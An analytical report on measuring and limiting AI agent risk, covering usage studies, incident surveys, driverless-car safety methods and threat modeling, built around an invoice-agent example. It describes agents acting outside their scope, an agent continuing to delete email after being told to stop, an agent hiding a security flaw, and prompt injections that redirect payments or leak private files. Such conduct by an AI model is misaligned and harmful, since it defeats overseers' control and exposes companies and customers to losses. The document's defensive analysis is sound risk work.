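By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. New users switch to automatic approval of everything in about 20% of sessions, and people who have used it for around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder work.

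The number of times users interrupt an agent is a poor measure of near misses. In 32% of interruptions, the user was supplying missing context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they had enough help to continue on their own.

Among the tool calls from other companies' agents, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The figure fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex, where agents had the most decisions to make. Claude judged this from the text around each call. The researchers found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so they treat the figures as upper bounds. They also couldn't see whether a customer reviewed the agent's work afterwards.

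In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 53% of organizations let agents work alone on low-risk tasks but review riskier actions, 24% keep a person involved in most tasks, and 13% report fully autonomous agents. These results may resemble Anthropic's 73% only by coincidence, because the survey counts organizations and Anthropic's study counts tool calls. An organization that reviews only its riskiest actions might review very few calls.

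### How many actions are risky or irreversible

Anthropic's researchers also had Claude rate the risk of each tool call from 1 to 10, and the vast majority were rated low. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Some of the riskiest groups of calls seemed to be security tests, which the researchers couldn't reliably tell apart from real work.

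The 0.8% is a share of tool calls, so it can understate the share of tasks that include an irreversible action. Suppose a company gives its agents 1,000 coding tasks of 200 calls each and 1,000 email tasks of five calls each, and the only irreversible call is the last one in each email task, which sends a message. Only about 0.5% of the calls are irreversible, but half of the tasks end with one. Anthropic acknowledges that sampling by tool call gives too much weight to long tasks.

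*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 tools that developers had published for the Model Context Protocol. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something, rather than read or analyze it, rose from 27% to 65% of use. This is compatible with Anthropic's 0.8% figure for irreversible actions, because people can usually undo a change such as a file edit.

Stein found that most of these tools support medium-stakes work. Financial transactions are a growing high-stakes exception. The stakes ratings come from a database of occupations that scores how much a worker's decisions matter, so a harmless tool and a dangerous one could get the same rating if they support the same job. Stein also estimated use from downloads, which don't show whether an agent ever called the tool, and the data exclude companies' private tools.

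These studies measure exposure but not the resulting harm. OpenAI has published a rare figure that includes both. According to IT Brief UK, a technology news site, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months, and no real conversation triggered the most serious alert. That is encouraging for OpenAI's own programmers, provided the monitor detects serious failures.

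### What companies say has happened

The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at organizations with at least 1,000 employees. Cequence, a security vendor that sells protection for agents, commissioned the survey. EMA asked whether an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorized access. According to TechInformed, 29% reported a measurable impact on the organization, 36% reported a near miss caught before it had a material impact, just over a third knew of no such action, and 1% were unsure.

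The headline figure of 65% combines the first two groups, so more than half of it is near misses rather than realized harm. EMA didn't break the impacts down by type or severity, so the 29% covers anything from a minor operational problem to a serious data leak.

A Harris Poll survey for Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI, questioned 685 chief information officers in eight countries, according to The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026). In the UK, 53% said they had seen an agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers, compared with 31% overall.

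It isn't clear why the UK figure is so much higher. The UK sample may have been small, since an earlier survey in the series had only 75 British respondents out of 600, according to IT Brief UK. If the later survey had a similar number, the 53% would represent about 40 people, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. That margin is too wide to support a headline about "over half" of British firms, but sampling error wouldn't explain the whole gap with other countries.

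Three more surveys asked about security incidents. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) describes a survey commissioned by Zenity, an AI security company. DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) covers a survey of 900 technology leaders in Britain and the US by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents. Kelly's *88% of UK firms have had an "agentic security incident"* (2026) reports on a poll of cybersecurity leaders by ServiceNow, a business-software company.

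| Survey and sponsor | What counted | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EMA for Cequence | Action outside scope, with measurable impact | 29% |
| Harris Poll for Dataiku, all countries | Policy breach affecting business or customers | 31% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | Security incident involving an agent, past year | 47% |
| Gravitee | Security or privacy incident related to an agent, past year | 52% |
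| Harris Poll for Dataiku, UK only | Policy breach affecting business or customers | 53% |
| EMA for Cequence | Action outside scope, including near misses | 65% |
| ServiceNow, UK only | Security incident related to an agent, past year | 88% |

The figures vary partly because the surveys define incidents differently. The two lowest, 29% and 31%, cover only incidents that affected the business, and they are close even though different firms surveyed different people. Surveys that count any security incident report higher figures, as does EMA when it includes near misses.

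But definitions don't obviously explain the gap between Gravitee's 52% and ServiceNow's 88%. Both surveys asked about the past year, and Gravitee's category looks broader because it includes privacy incidents. ServiceNow polled only cybersecurity leaders, who may hear about more incidents than other executives or use the word more freely. Gravitee's results are also hard to reconcile with each other. DIGIT reports that 58% of respondents had revoked an agent's access during a live security incident, which is more than the 52% who reported an agent-related incident. Some of those revocations may have happened more than a year ago, or during incidents that an agent didn't cause.

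### Who was in the sample and what they could know

The incident rate a survey reports depends heavily on how many of the companies surveyed use agents. EMA accepted organizations that were still evaluating them. The data-security company Rubrik supported a survey of 804 executives that included only organizations already running agents. In a broader survey by the Ponemon Institute, only 38% of respondents said their organizations had fully or partly adopted agents, according to ASIS International, an association for security professionals. If 60% of companies that use agents have had an incident, a survey limited to those companies will show a 60% incident rate, but the rate will be about 30% if only half the companies surveyed use agents.

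Respondents also can't report what they didn't notice. Mascellino (2026) reports in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* that 47% of EMA's sample lacked a reliable inventory of their agents, and just over 46% couldn't easily produce a full record of what an agent had done in the past 30 days. Seven organizations said they usually learned about out-of-scope behavior from a customer or partner.

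A company that improves its monitoring may report more incidents even if no more occur. In Gravitee's survey, financial firms had comparatively strong controls but also the highest share of incidents, at 66%. They may use agents more or for riskier work, or they may be better at noticing when something goes wrong.

### What 300 leaders expected

The highest figure is a forecast. In February 2026, the research company TechStudio surveyed 300 leaders in security, fraud, identity and AI for Arkose Labs, which sells fraud and bot protection. Ninety-seven percent of them expected a "material" security or fraud incident driven by AI agents within 12 months, and 49% expected one within six.

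"Material" covered financial loss, customer impact, operational disruption and regulatory exposure. The incident could come from a company's own agent or from an outsider's agent attacking the company, so much of the 97% may reflect fear of criminals using AI. Arkose's report also doesn't make clear whether the leaders meant an incident at their own company. If they meant an incident at any company, such a high figure would be unsurprising.

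The 12 months aren't over yet, and later surveys can't show whether the leaders were right because those surveys covered different people and different events. Arkose's margin of error of 5.6 percentage points accounts only for chance variation in a random sample of 300, not for who agreed to take part or how they understood the question.

### How sponsors and wording affect the results

Every sponsor of these surveys sells products for building, managing or securing agents. The answers may still be accurate, but sponsors influence the questions and choose which results to headline. The Arkose Labs (2026) press release described a material incident within 12 months as an "imminent large-scale" one. Arkose also asked respondents to name their biggest concern that current tools are "not adequately designed to address", which assumes the tools are inadequate.

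Journalists can also misrepresent survey results. The headline of Cawley (2026), *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*, suggests an agent escaping control, but the chief information officers had reported breaches of company policy. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* describes EMA's 29% as a share of the companies that had seen out-of-scope actions, when it is a share of all the companies surveyed. IT Brew's version would reduce the number of companies with measurable impact from about 59 to 38.

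Headlines can also understate a result. The Cloud Security Alliance announced that 53% of organizations had seen agents exceed their permissions, but that figure covers only those that answered "occasionally or sometimes". Only 8% answered "never", so the share that had seen this at least once could be well above 53%, depending on how the remaining 39% answered.

Developers, by contrast, have an incentive to understate the risk. Anthropic sells agents, and its figures make them look mostly harmless. Its study is still better evidence of what agents do than the surveys are, because Anthropic examined actual tool calls and explained how its estimates could be wrong.

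### Whether the usage data and surveys conflict

At first sight, it's hard to see how most agent actions can be low-risk when half of companies report incidents. But the usage studies count actions and the surveys count companies, and a company needs only one bad action in a year to answer yes. Suppose each task has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an incident, independently of the others. The share of companies with at least one incident then depends on how much they use their agents:

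| Tasks per company in a year | Companies with at least one incident |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 200,000 | 86% |

The last two figures are close to EMA's 65% and ServiceNow's 88%, although the agents are equally reliable in every row. A high share of companies with incidents is therefore compatible with a very low failure rate per task, though this doesn't show that the real rate is 1 in 100,000. Gravitee found that the proportion of organizations with more than 150 agents rose from 7% to 16% between April and November 2026, so growth in the number of agents should by itself produce some increase in reported incidents.

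The same difference in counting explains why software work appears more common in usage data than in company surveys. It made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample and 90% of the downloads in Stein's. But in EMA's survey, more organizations used agents for IT help desks (56%) than for software development (38%), according to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*. A help-desk agent may need only a few calls to reset a password, while a coding agent can make hundreds, so the minority of companies that use coding agents could easily generate most of the tool calls.

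Differing definitions therefore explain some of the disagreement among the surveys, but the gap between surveys and usage data is due more to exposure, meaning the number of tasks agents carry out. Researchers could narrow this gap by asking companies how many tasks their agents carried out and how many incidents they caused, instead of only whether an incident had occurred. Many companies couldn't answer yet, as only one in eight of Gravitee's respondents could fully reconstruct what an agent had done 30 days earlier.

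## Whether autonomous-vehicle safety methods carry over to agents

Companies that run driverless cars can calculate a failure rate per mile because they log every mile and US rules require them to report crashes. Few companies can yet calculate a comparable rate for agents. Driverless-car companies have also had to decide when a person should take over, where a car may drive, what it should do when something goes wrong, and how much evidence they need before it carries passengers. Companies that deploy agents could borrow these methods, but some depend on features of driving that office work lacks.

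### Levels of automation

The best-known method is a six-level scale, from 0 to 5, in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The document is published by SAE, an association of engineers, and is usually called J3016. The scale defines each level by the roles of the person, the driving system and the rest of the vehicle. At Levels 0 to 2, a person is responsible for the driving, even if the car helps with steering and braking. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over. A Level 4 car doesn't need that person in those conditions, and a Level 5 car can drive anywhere a human driver could.

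The levels are useful because they define what the person in the car must do, but even specialists can misread them. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy that recommends the same levels for robots and medical machines, writes that a Level 3 system needs human monitoring at all times. According to Connected Automated Driving's online glossary entry *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), J3016 only requires a person who can drive and who will respond if the car requests help or obviously fails. Someone reading a book might meet that requirement but would not be monitoring the system.

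Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose a similar scale for agents, based on the user's role. Applied to an agent that handles invoices, it might look like this:

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | Opens each invoice and asks the agent to read out the total |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work with the agent and can edit its entries |
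| 3 | Consultant | Answers the agent's questions, such as which budget to charge |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off large payments and supplies missing passwords |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the log and can only switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent still has low autonomy if it must consult someone before every action. They suggest an outside body could certify the highest level at which an agent will operate. The certificate would lapse if the developer changed the agent's model, prompts, tools or surroundings, although renewal after a minor change could be quick.

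*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a related idea that ExxonMobil has put into practice. Each system gets two ratings, one for what it can do (C1 to C5) and one for what the company allows it to do (A1 to A5). The capability rating is the upper limit for the permission rating. Reviewers then lower the permission rating until they consider the risk acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the team has to redesign the system.

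One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can do the whole job from a general request, which makes it a C4, but the company runs it at A3, where a person supervises and approves the consequential steps. Another system answers engineers' questions about oil wells, using about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of C3, but the company runs it at A2, where it only gives advice, because nobody can undo a bad choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

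These decisions look sensible, and Zheng and colleagues show that a company can apply the scheme, but they report no incident rates from before or after its adoption, so we can't tell whether it prevents harm. The scheme also depends on judging correctly what is reversible. Zheng and colleagues justify A3 for the data system partly by saying that its repairs are reversible, but they also warn that an unsupervised repair could lower data quality without anyone noticing, in which case nobody would know to reverse it.

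A bigger problem is that an agent's autonomy level is a poor guide to how much damage it can do. J3016's levels all describe the same task, driving a vehicle on a road, so a failure at any level can cause a crash. An agent at the observer level might only sort lunch orders, while one at the operator level might send wire transfers. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) therefore add a second scale for what the agent can access or do. It runs from working only with text that the user supplies, through read-only access and changes that are easy to undo, to payments and other actions that are hard to undo. They suggest that high autonomy is reasonable for an agent that only reads.

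That is true of their example, an agent that scans new legislation, but less true of an agent that reads confidential records and can also open web pages. A prompt injection could make the second agent put a customer's details into the web address it requests, which would send data out of the company even though the request counts as reading.

It is probably better for a deployer to set a level for each action than for each agent. The invoice agent could read and match invoices and prepare payments alone, but need approval to send money to anyone new. This keeps the useful part of J3016, that everyone knows who has to act, without requiring one number to describe a whole agent.

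### Operational design domains

A car's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work, such as particular roads, weather and times of day. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Khlaaf argues that AI systems need the same kind of limit, because nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every possible use. Aviation regulators likewise certify a particular aircraft design rather than aircraft in general.

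Khlaaf proposes describing an AI system's ODD under five headings. For the invoice agent, they could be filled in like this:

| Heading | Example for an invoice agent |
| --- | --- |
| Application | Paying a company's suppliers |
| Users and other people involved | The clerk who approves payments, and the suppliers |
| Vector, or where harm can enter | An emailed invoice, or the link to the bank |
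| Protected characteristics | The language a supplier writes in |
| Assets | Money, bank details and the payment records |

Assessors then work through combinations of these headings and write down each hazard, with its trigger and possible effects. This agent, for example, might reject more invoices from suppliers who write in imperfect English, so those suppliers get paid late. Assessors rate each hazard by severity and likelihood, choose a safeguard, and rate the hazard again. Khlaaf prefers this to the scores that security teams give to vulnerabilities.

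Khlaaf's headings help people think of hazards before an agent starts work. They don't tell anyone whether the agent is inside its domain on a particular Tuesday. For that, the deployer needs limits that software can check. The following ODD is invented, for a company that pays 10,000 invoices a month:

| | Inside the domain | Sign that the agent has left it | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
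| Vendors | 180 approved suppliers whose bank details have not changed for 30 days | A new supplier, or an account number that differs from the record | The invoice waits while an employee phones the supplier on a number already on file |
| Amounts | Up to $5,000 per invoice, and $50,000 in total between reviews by the finance team | A payment would exceed either limit | The payment system refuses it and alerts the finance team |
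| Documents | Invoices in English and US dollars that match a purchase order and a delivery record | No match, another currency, or text in the file that doesn't show on the page | The file goes to a clerk, and the agent doesn't read it |
| Actions | Reading invoices, matching them to orders, and preparing and sending payments | An attempt to change bank details, sign a contract or use another credential | The tool refuses, and the agent can start no new payments until someone has read the log |
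| Software | The model version, instructions and tools that the company tested | Any of these changes | The agent prepares payments but an employee sends them until the company has repeated its tests |

With these limits, the agent could not renew the document-signing subscription from OpenAI's example, because the renewal has no purchase order. The limits would also have to change as the business does. With 10,000 invoices a month, a $50,000 total would require reviews many times a day unless most invoices were tiny, so the finance team would have to review that often, raise the total or give the agent only some of the work.

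The checks need to run in ordinary software outside the model. If the model decides whether an invoice is within the domain, an attacker who can mislead it about the payment can probably mislead it about the domain too. It also helps to watch for gradual changes that no single check would catch. If the share of invoices going to clerks rises from its usual 5% to 15% in a week, the suppliers or the agent may have changed, even if every payment so far was correct.

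*Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) points out that an ODD can give false confidence. People write it in terms they understand, such as rain or road markings, but the model processes arrays of numbers and may have trouble with something those terms don't cover. In one example, an image-recognition model mistakes street art on a building for a bus. In another, a test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, kept changing its classification of a woman pushing a bicycle before it hit and killed her.

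The same could happen with an invoice that meets every condition in the table. The agent might confuse a unit price with a total when the two appear in neighboring columns, a condition no clerk would have thought to list. Ryan and McDermid recommend probing the model to find where it actually works, although they aren't sure how feasible this is. For invoices, the deployer could at least vary the layout, length and wording of test documents and see where errors become more common.

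### Falling back to a safe state

When a driverless car can't continue, it should reach what J3016 calls a minimal risk condition, for example by pulling over and stopping. At Level 3 a person may have to do this, while at Levels 4 and 5 the car does it. Connected Automated Driving's *dynamic driving task fallback* notes that driving and fallback are separate functions, and a system capable of one may not be capable of the other. Likewise, an agent that pays invoices well may not stop safely when it can't continue, so a company should test its fallback separately.

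Even for cars, the right fallback can be unclear. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the minimal risk condition ambiguous. A stopped car is also an obstacle, and Waymo's safety figures include crashes in which someone hits one of its stopped cars.

Stopping is harder for an agent when its task changes several systems. To pay an invoice, an agent might prepare the payment, send it to the bank, record it in the company's accounts and notify the supplier. The consequences of stopping depend on when it happens:

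| When the agent stops | What it leaves behind | Safe next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After preparing the payment | A draft that has had no effect | Leave it for an employee |
| After sending the request, with no reply from the bank | Nobody knows whether the money moved | Ask the bank about that payment before trying again |
| After the bank has paid, before recording it | The money is gone, but the invoice looks unpaid | Record the payment, then stop |
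| After recording the payment | Correct accounts, but the supplier may ask where the money is | Stop, and have an employee send the notice |

Stopping immediately is safe in the first case and mostly harmless in the last. In the second and third, a clerk or a restarted agent could easily pay the same invoice twice. Stopping would then cause a loss that finishing the task would have avoided.

Databases usually solve this by treating a group of changes as one transaction that happens completely or not at all. But the bank's system and the company's accounts belong to different organizations, and the company can't cancel a completed bank transfer by undoing a change in its own records. It can instead give every payment a unique reference, so that the bank rejects a second request with the same one. It can also record what the agent is about to do, and have ordinary software finish the record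 if the agent stops.

These precautions affect the design of the off switch. If a company revokes all of an agent's credentials at once, the agent can't record a payment it has just sent. Blocking new payments first and letting the agent complete the records would be safer. The block has to work even if the agent doesn't follow instructions, because the agent that deleted the Meta director's email kept going after she told it to stop.

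Safin and Balta describe some ways to avoid leaving an agent's work half-finished. One is to save changes as drafts or pending records that people can review before they become final. They also distinguish checkpoints, where the agent pauses at a fixed step, from escalation, where it pauses when it judges that it can't continue safely. Escalation takes less of people's time, but it fails when the agent is confidently wrong. Checkpoints work regardless of the agent's confidence, but Feng and colleagues worry that people who approve requests all day will stop reading them. Safin and Balta illustrate their methods with examples from public administration and don't measure how many errors the methods prevent.

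A safe state for the company may not be safe for others. If the invoice agent hands everything to a clerk on Friday afternoon, a small supplier might be paid too late to pay its own staff. A deployer should decide in advance how long work can wait and who will do it. It should also count losses from stopping the agent as well as losses from errors.

### How much failure-free use is enough

A company whose agent has never had a serious failure may want to know what this proves. Suppose each payment has the same chance *p* of a serious failure, independently of the others. The chance of making *n* payments without a failure is then:

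(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a run this long would have only a 5% chance of containing no failures. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the company needs about 3 million payments without a failure.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, used the same reasoning to calculate how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove that they were safe. Human drivers in the US had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that they did no worse, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. The table compares this with the invoice agent, assuming one payment per invoice.

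| What the company wants to show | Failure-free exposure | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 serious failure per 1,000 payments | 3,000 payments | 9 days |
| Under 1 per 100,000 | 300,000 payments | 2.5 years |
| Under 1 per million | 3 million payments | 25 years |
| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years for 100 cars driving nonstop |

These are minimums, since a single failure among the payments would raise the requirement for the one-in-a-million claim from 3 million to about 4.7 million. Measuring a rate takes more data than showing that it is below some limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving.

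The company also has to notice the failures. If it would catch only half of them, a record with no known failures supports a bound of 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*, and the 25 years become 50.

The payments must also be comparable and independent, and the rule is easiest to misuse when they aren't. The 10,000 invoices in a month might come from 180 suppliers, each with its own template. If the agent's errors depend mainly on the template, the company has tested closer to 180 cases than 10,000. The bound for a similar supplier that joins next month would then be nearer to 3/180, or 1.7%, than to 0.03%.

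Pooling records from many companies would shorten the wait. A hundred companies like this one would make 3 million payments in three months. But they would need nearly the same model, tools, instructions and checks for the total to mean much, and they would have to agree on what counts as serious.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list objects that Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if its mileage were the only thing known about it. Engineers take many precautions when they build a car, so they have reasons for confidence before it drives a mile, and the miles add to those reasons. The objection is fair and applies to agents with enforced limits. But the contributor also warns that the miles count fully as evidence only if conditions stay the same, and that people still claim great safety on far too little evidence.

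### Waymo's crash record and the freeway ban

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. This is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare its rate of fatal crashes with that of human drivers. As Kalra and Paddock expected, it can draw conclusions about less severe crashes because they are more common.

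Waymo reports that its cars had 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Its cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault and publishes the data so that others can check its calculations.

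To estimate how often human drivers crash, Waymo's researchers used police records and mileage estimates from the same counties, gave more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most, and adjusted for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to the police. No one has made a similar estimate of how often clerks make mistakes when paying invoices.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also found a large reduction in crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. The two studies' results differ more for individual cities. The institute's figures below come from ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

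| City | Reduction in crashes (insurers' institute) | Reduction in injury crashes (Waymo) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 76% | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 71% | 65% |
| San Francisco | 35% | 90% |

San Francisco has the smallest crash reduction in one study and the largest in the other. The studies count different crashes, and the percentage reduction also depends heavily on the human baseline. In Waymo's data, its cars' injury rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Phoenix (0.56), but the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco. A company that says its agent makes 80% fewer errors than people should explain how it measured the human error rate.

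On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 and that a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps, but the problem continued. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* quotes the department's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

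The ban is consistent with the crash record, which covers only surface streets. Waymo leaves freeways out because it has driven too few miles on them. Its good record on surface streets was weak evidence about how its cars would handle a closed freeway lane. Similarly, a million correct payments to domestic suppliers would be weak evidence about how an agent would handle its first payments to foreign ones, so the company should start a new count for those.

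The ban also shows the value of acting before harm occurs. The department didn't need a crash rate to object to cars entering places where people were working. A deployer can likewise restrict an agent for trying to use a forbidden credential, even if the attempt failed and did no harm.

### Safety cases

Because accumulating enough driving exposure takes so long, Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a new version of its software is ready. Ryan and McDermid define a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. Waymo makes this argument before release, then uses crash data to check whether its process was sound. The order matters because Waymo's published crash rates combine many versions of the software, so they can't show whether the latest one is safe.

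A safety case for the invoice agent could start from the claim that it will send a serious wrong payment less than once in a million invoices. The deployer could support this with two smaller claims. The agent attempts such a payment at most once in 1,000 invoices, and a separate check misses at most one in 1,000 of those attempts. If both are true, the combined rate is at most:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million

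By the 3/*n* rule, the company could support the first claim if the agent handled about 3,000 invoices without a serious error. It could support the second if the check stopped all of about 3,000 wrong payments used to test it. The two claims together would need about 6,000 tests instead of 3 million. Since each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, the company could be at least 90% confident in both, and slightly larger tests would raise that to 95%.

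This saving depends on the second claim holding for the wrong payments the agent attempts, which may differ from those the testers invented. If a fraudster forges a purchase order and both the agent and the check rely on it, both will fail, and the true rate could be close to one in 1,000. A check that compares the account number with an independently confirmed record would be much stronger than a second AI model that reads the same invoice.

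Some parts of the case need little statistical evidence. If the payment system is ordinary software with a fixed $50,000 limit, engineers can show that it refuses larger payments by inspecting the code and testing values around the limit, without running millions of payments. They also need to show that the agent has no other way to send money, which is the kind of assumption that failed at PocketOS.

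A safety case can still be wrong, especially if the team that wants to launch the agent also writes it. Someone else in the company should look for hazards it missed. The team also has to review the case whenever the model, tools or limits change. Waymo develops and tests its own software, but a company deploying an agent may depend on a vendor that retires old models on its own schedule.

### What a narrow deployment can restore

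There are good reasons to doubt the comparison between cars and agents. A car has one task, but an employee may ask an office agent for almost anything. Although vehicle software changes, the roads and controls are fairly stable, whereas a company can connect its agent to a new tool in an afternoon. Crashes and injuries are reasonably clear units of harm, but there is no similar unit for leaked records, bad contracts and unfair rejections. Car makers can also compare their cars with human drivers, but few companies have measured their clerks' performance, which they would need to do to make the same comparison for agents.

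Exponent recommends building physical limits into safety checks for robots and vehicles, because no AI system can make a car brake faster than its speed, weight and tires allow. Physics also limits how much damage one car can do in a second, whereas a software agent has no natural limit of this kind.

A deployer can remove many of these differences by giving the agent a narrow job. The invoice agent has one task, a fixed list of tools and a model version that the company has tested. Most of its failures have a cost in dollars. Payment limits and an hourly cap on the number of payments can constrain the agent in some of the ways that physics constrains a car. The company can also create the missing baseline. For a month, it could have the agent process the same invoices as the clerks without being able to pay anything, then have someone check every case where the agent and the clerks disagree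 and a sample of those where they agree.

Agents are easier to test than cars in this last respect. A company can run an agent on a year of old invoices overnight, and its errors in the test harm nobody. Such tests can't show how suppliers or fraudsters would have responded to the agent, but they can reveal many ordinary mistakes before it handles money.

Pan and colleagues found in interviews that many companies already work this way, at least in part. But restricting an agent to a narrow job gives up some of what makes agents attractive, and if the domain is narrow enough, a conventional program may do the job more cheaply. Coding agents are especially hard to confine without making them less useful, so limiting what they can change is more realistic than listing every situation they may face.

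An agent with a narrow job is also still exposed to hostile text. Road users sometimes behave badly, but few of them study a car's software and design a road sign to exploit it. The invoice agent reads documents from outside the company, and any of them could contain a prompt injection. Attackers choose cases where the agent is weakest and try again when they fail, so their attempts aren't independent of each other or comparable with ordinary invoices. Even 3 million clean payments would therefore not support a 3/*n* bound on the chance that a determined fraudster succeeds.

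## Whether cybersecurity methods carry over to agents

Security specialists expect determined fraudsters, so they focus more on limiting what a successful attacker can do than on estimating how often attacks succeed. Their methods are also practical for most large companies to borrow, because these companies already have a security team, access controls and a process for handling incidents. But many of the losses described so far involved no attacker, which makes the methods harder to apply to agents.

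### What governments and industry advise

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, who include the US National Security Agency and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, published their joint guidance on agents in May 2026. They advise companies to manage agent security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks instead of treating it as a separate field. Their reason is that an agent runs on ordinary hardware, software and networks, so it faces many of the same threats as other IT systems. They sort the risks into five categories:

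| Category | Example from the guidance |
| --- | --- |
| Privilege | An attacker takes over a minor tool and inherits a procurement agent's wide access |
| Design and configuration | A support agent checks permissions only at start-up, so an attacker can use an approval that should have lapsed |
| Behavior | An agent hides a security flaw it has found instead of reporting it |
| Structural | Agents keep handing each other an unclear task until the system runs short of resources and they start accepting false results |
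| Accountability | Several agents process a payment wrongly, and nobody can tell from the scattered logs which one caused the error |

Neither the structural nor the accountability example begins with an attacker, so the guidance covers more than traditional security advice. It is also more restrictive than many companies would like. The agencies want companies to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether they could drop a tedious process instead of automating it.

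Taken literally, this advice would rule out the agencies' own example of an agent that approves purchases. A company that followed it also wouldn't need the extra credentials they recommend for high-impact actions or the human approval they recommend for high-stakes ones. The agencies probably expect some companies to use agents for riskier tasks than they recommend. It is also hard to judge from the task alone whether an agent is "low-risk". An agent that summarizes meetings could do a lot of damage if it can also send email from the chief executive's account.

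*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-5) reports wide agreement among industry respondents that agents bring new threats and that security worries are holding back adoption. Respondents also widely agreed that familiar cybersecurity principles remain relevant but need adapting.

*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026), a review of more than 80 of the responses for the Technology Policy Institute, found that respondents most often asked NIST to extend its existing frameworks. The controls they recommended most were least privilege, isolation, and checks while the agent is running. This agreement isn't evidence that the controls work. Many of the respondents sell identity, monitoring or isolation products, and Wallsten and Lam note that several promoted their own approach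 to agent identity as the foundation for a standard.

### Threat modeling

Threat modeling means working out, usually before a system goes live, who might attack it, how they could get in, what they could do, and what would stop them. The agencies' procurement agent, which handles purchases, contracts and messages to vendors, is a good test case. A simple threat model for it might look like this:

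| Way in | What an attacker could do | Possible control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A vendor's email or quote | Hide instructions that change where a payment goes | The agent can't change bank details |
| A tool, such as a currency converter | Return false prices, or use the agent's access | The agent can use only approved versions of tools, and each tool gets its own narrow access |
| The agent's credentials | Steal them and pose as the agent | Credentials expire when the task ends |
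| An employee's request | Get the agent to approve a purchase the employee couldn't | The payment system checks the employee's authority as well as the agent's |
| Another agent | Send a forged message that the goods have arrived | The payment system checks the warehouse's own record |

Most of this table would be familiar to a security team, except the first row. Because of prompt injection, the threat model has to include everything the agent reads as a possible route of attack.

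Agents can also combine tools in ways that nobody planned. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which planted instructions led an agent to combine two ordinary abilities by reading private files on the code-sharing site GitHub and then publishing their contents. Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical, because an agent with ten tools has 90 possible sequences of two different tools and 720 of three.

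The agencies suggest starting from published catalogs of attacks, such as MITRE ATLAS and the lists from OWASP, a software security nonprofit. They warn that ATLAS and OWASP's list for language models may miss attacks specific to agents.

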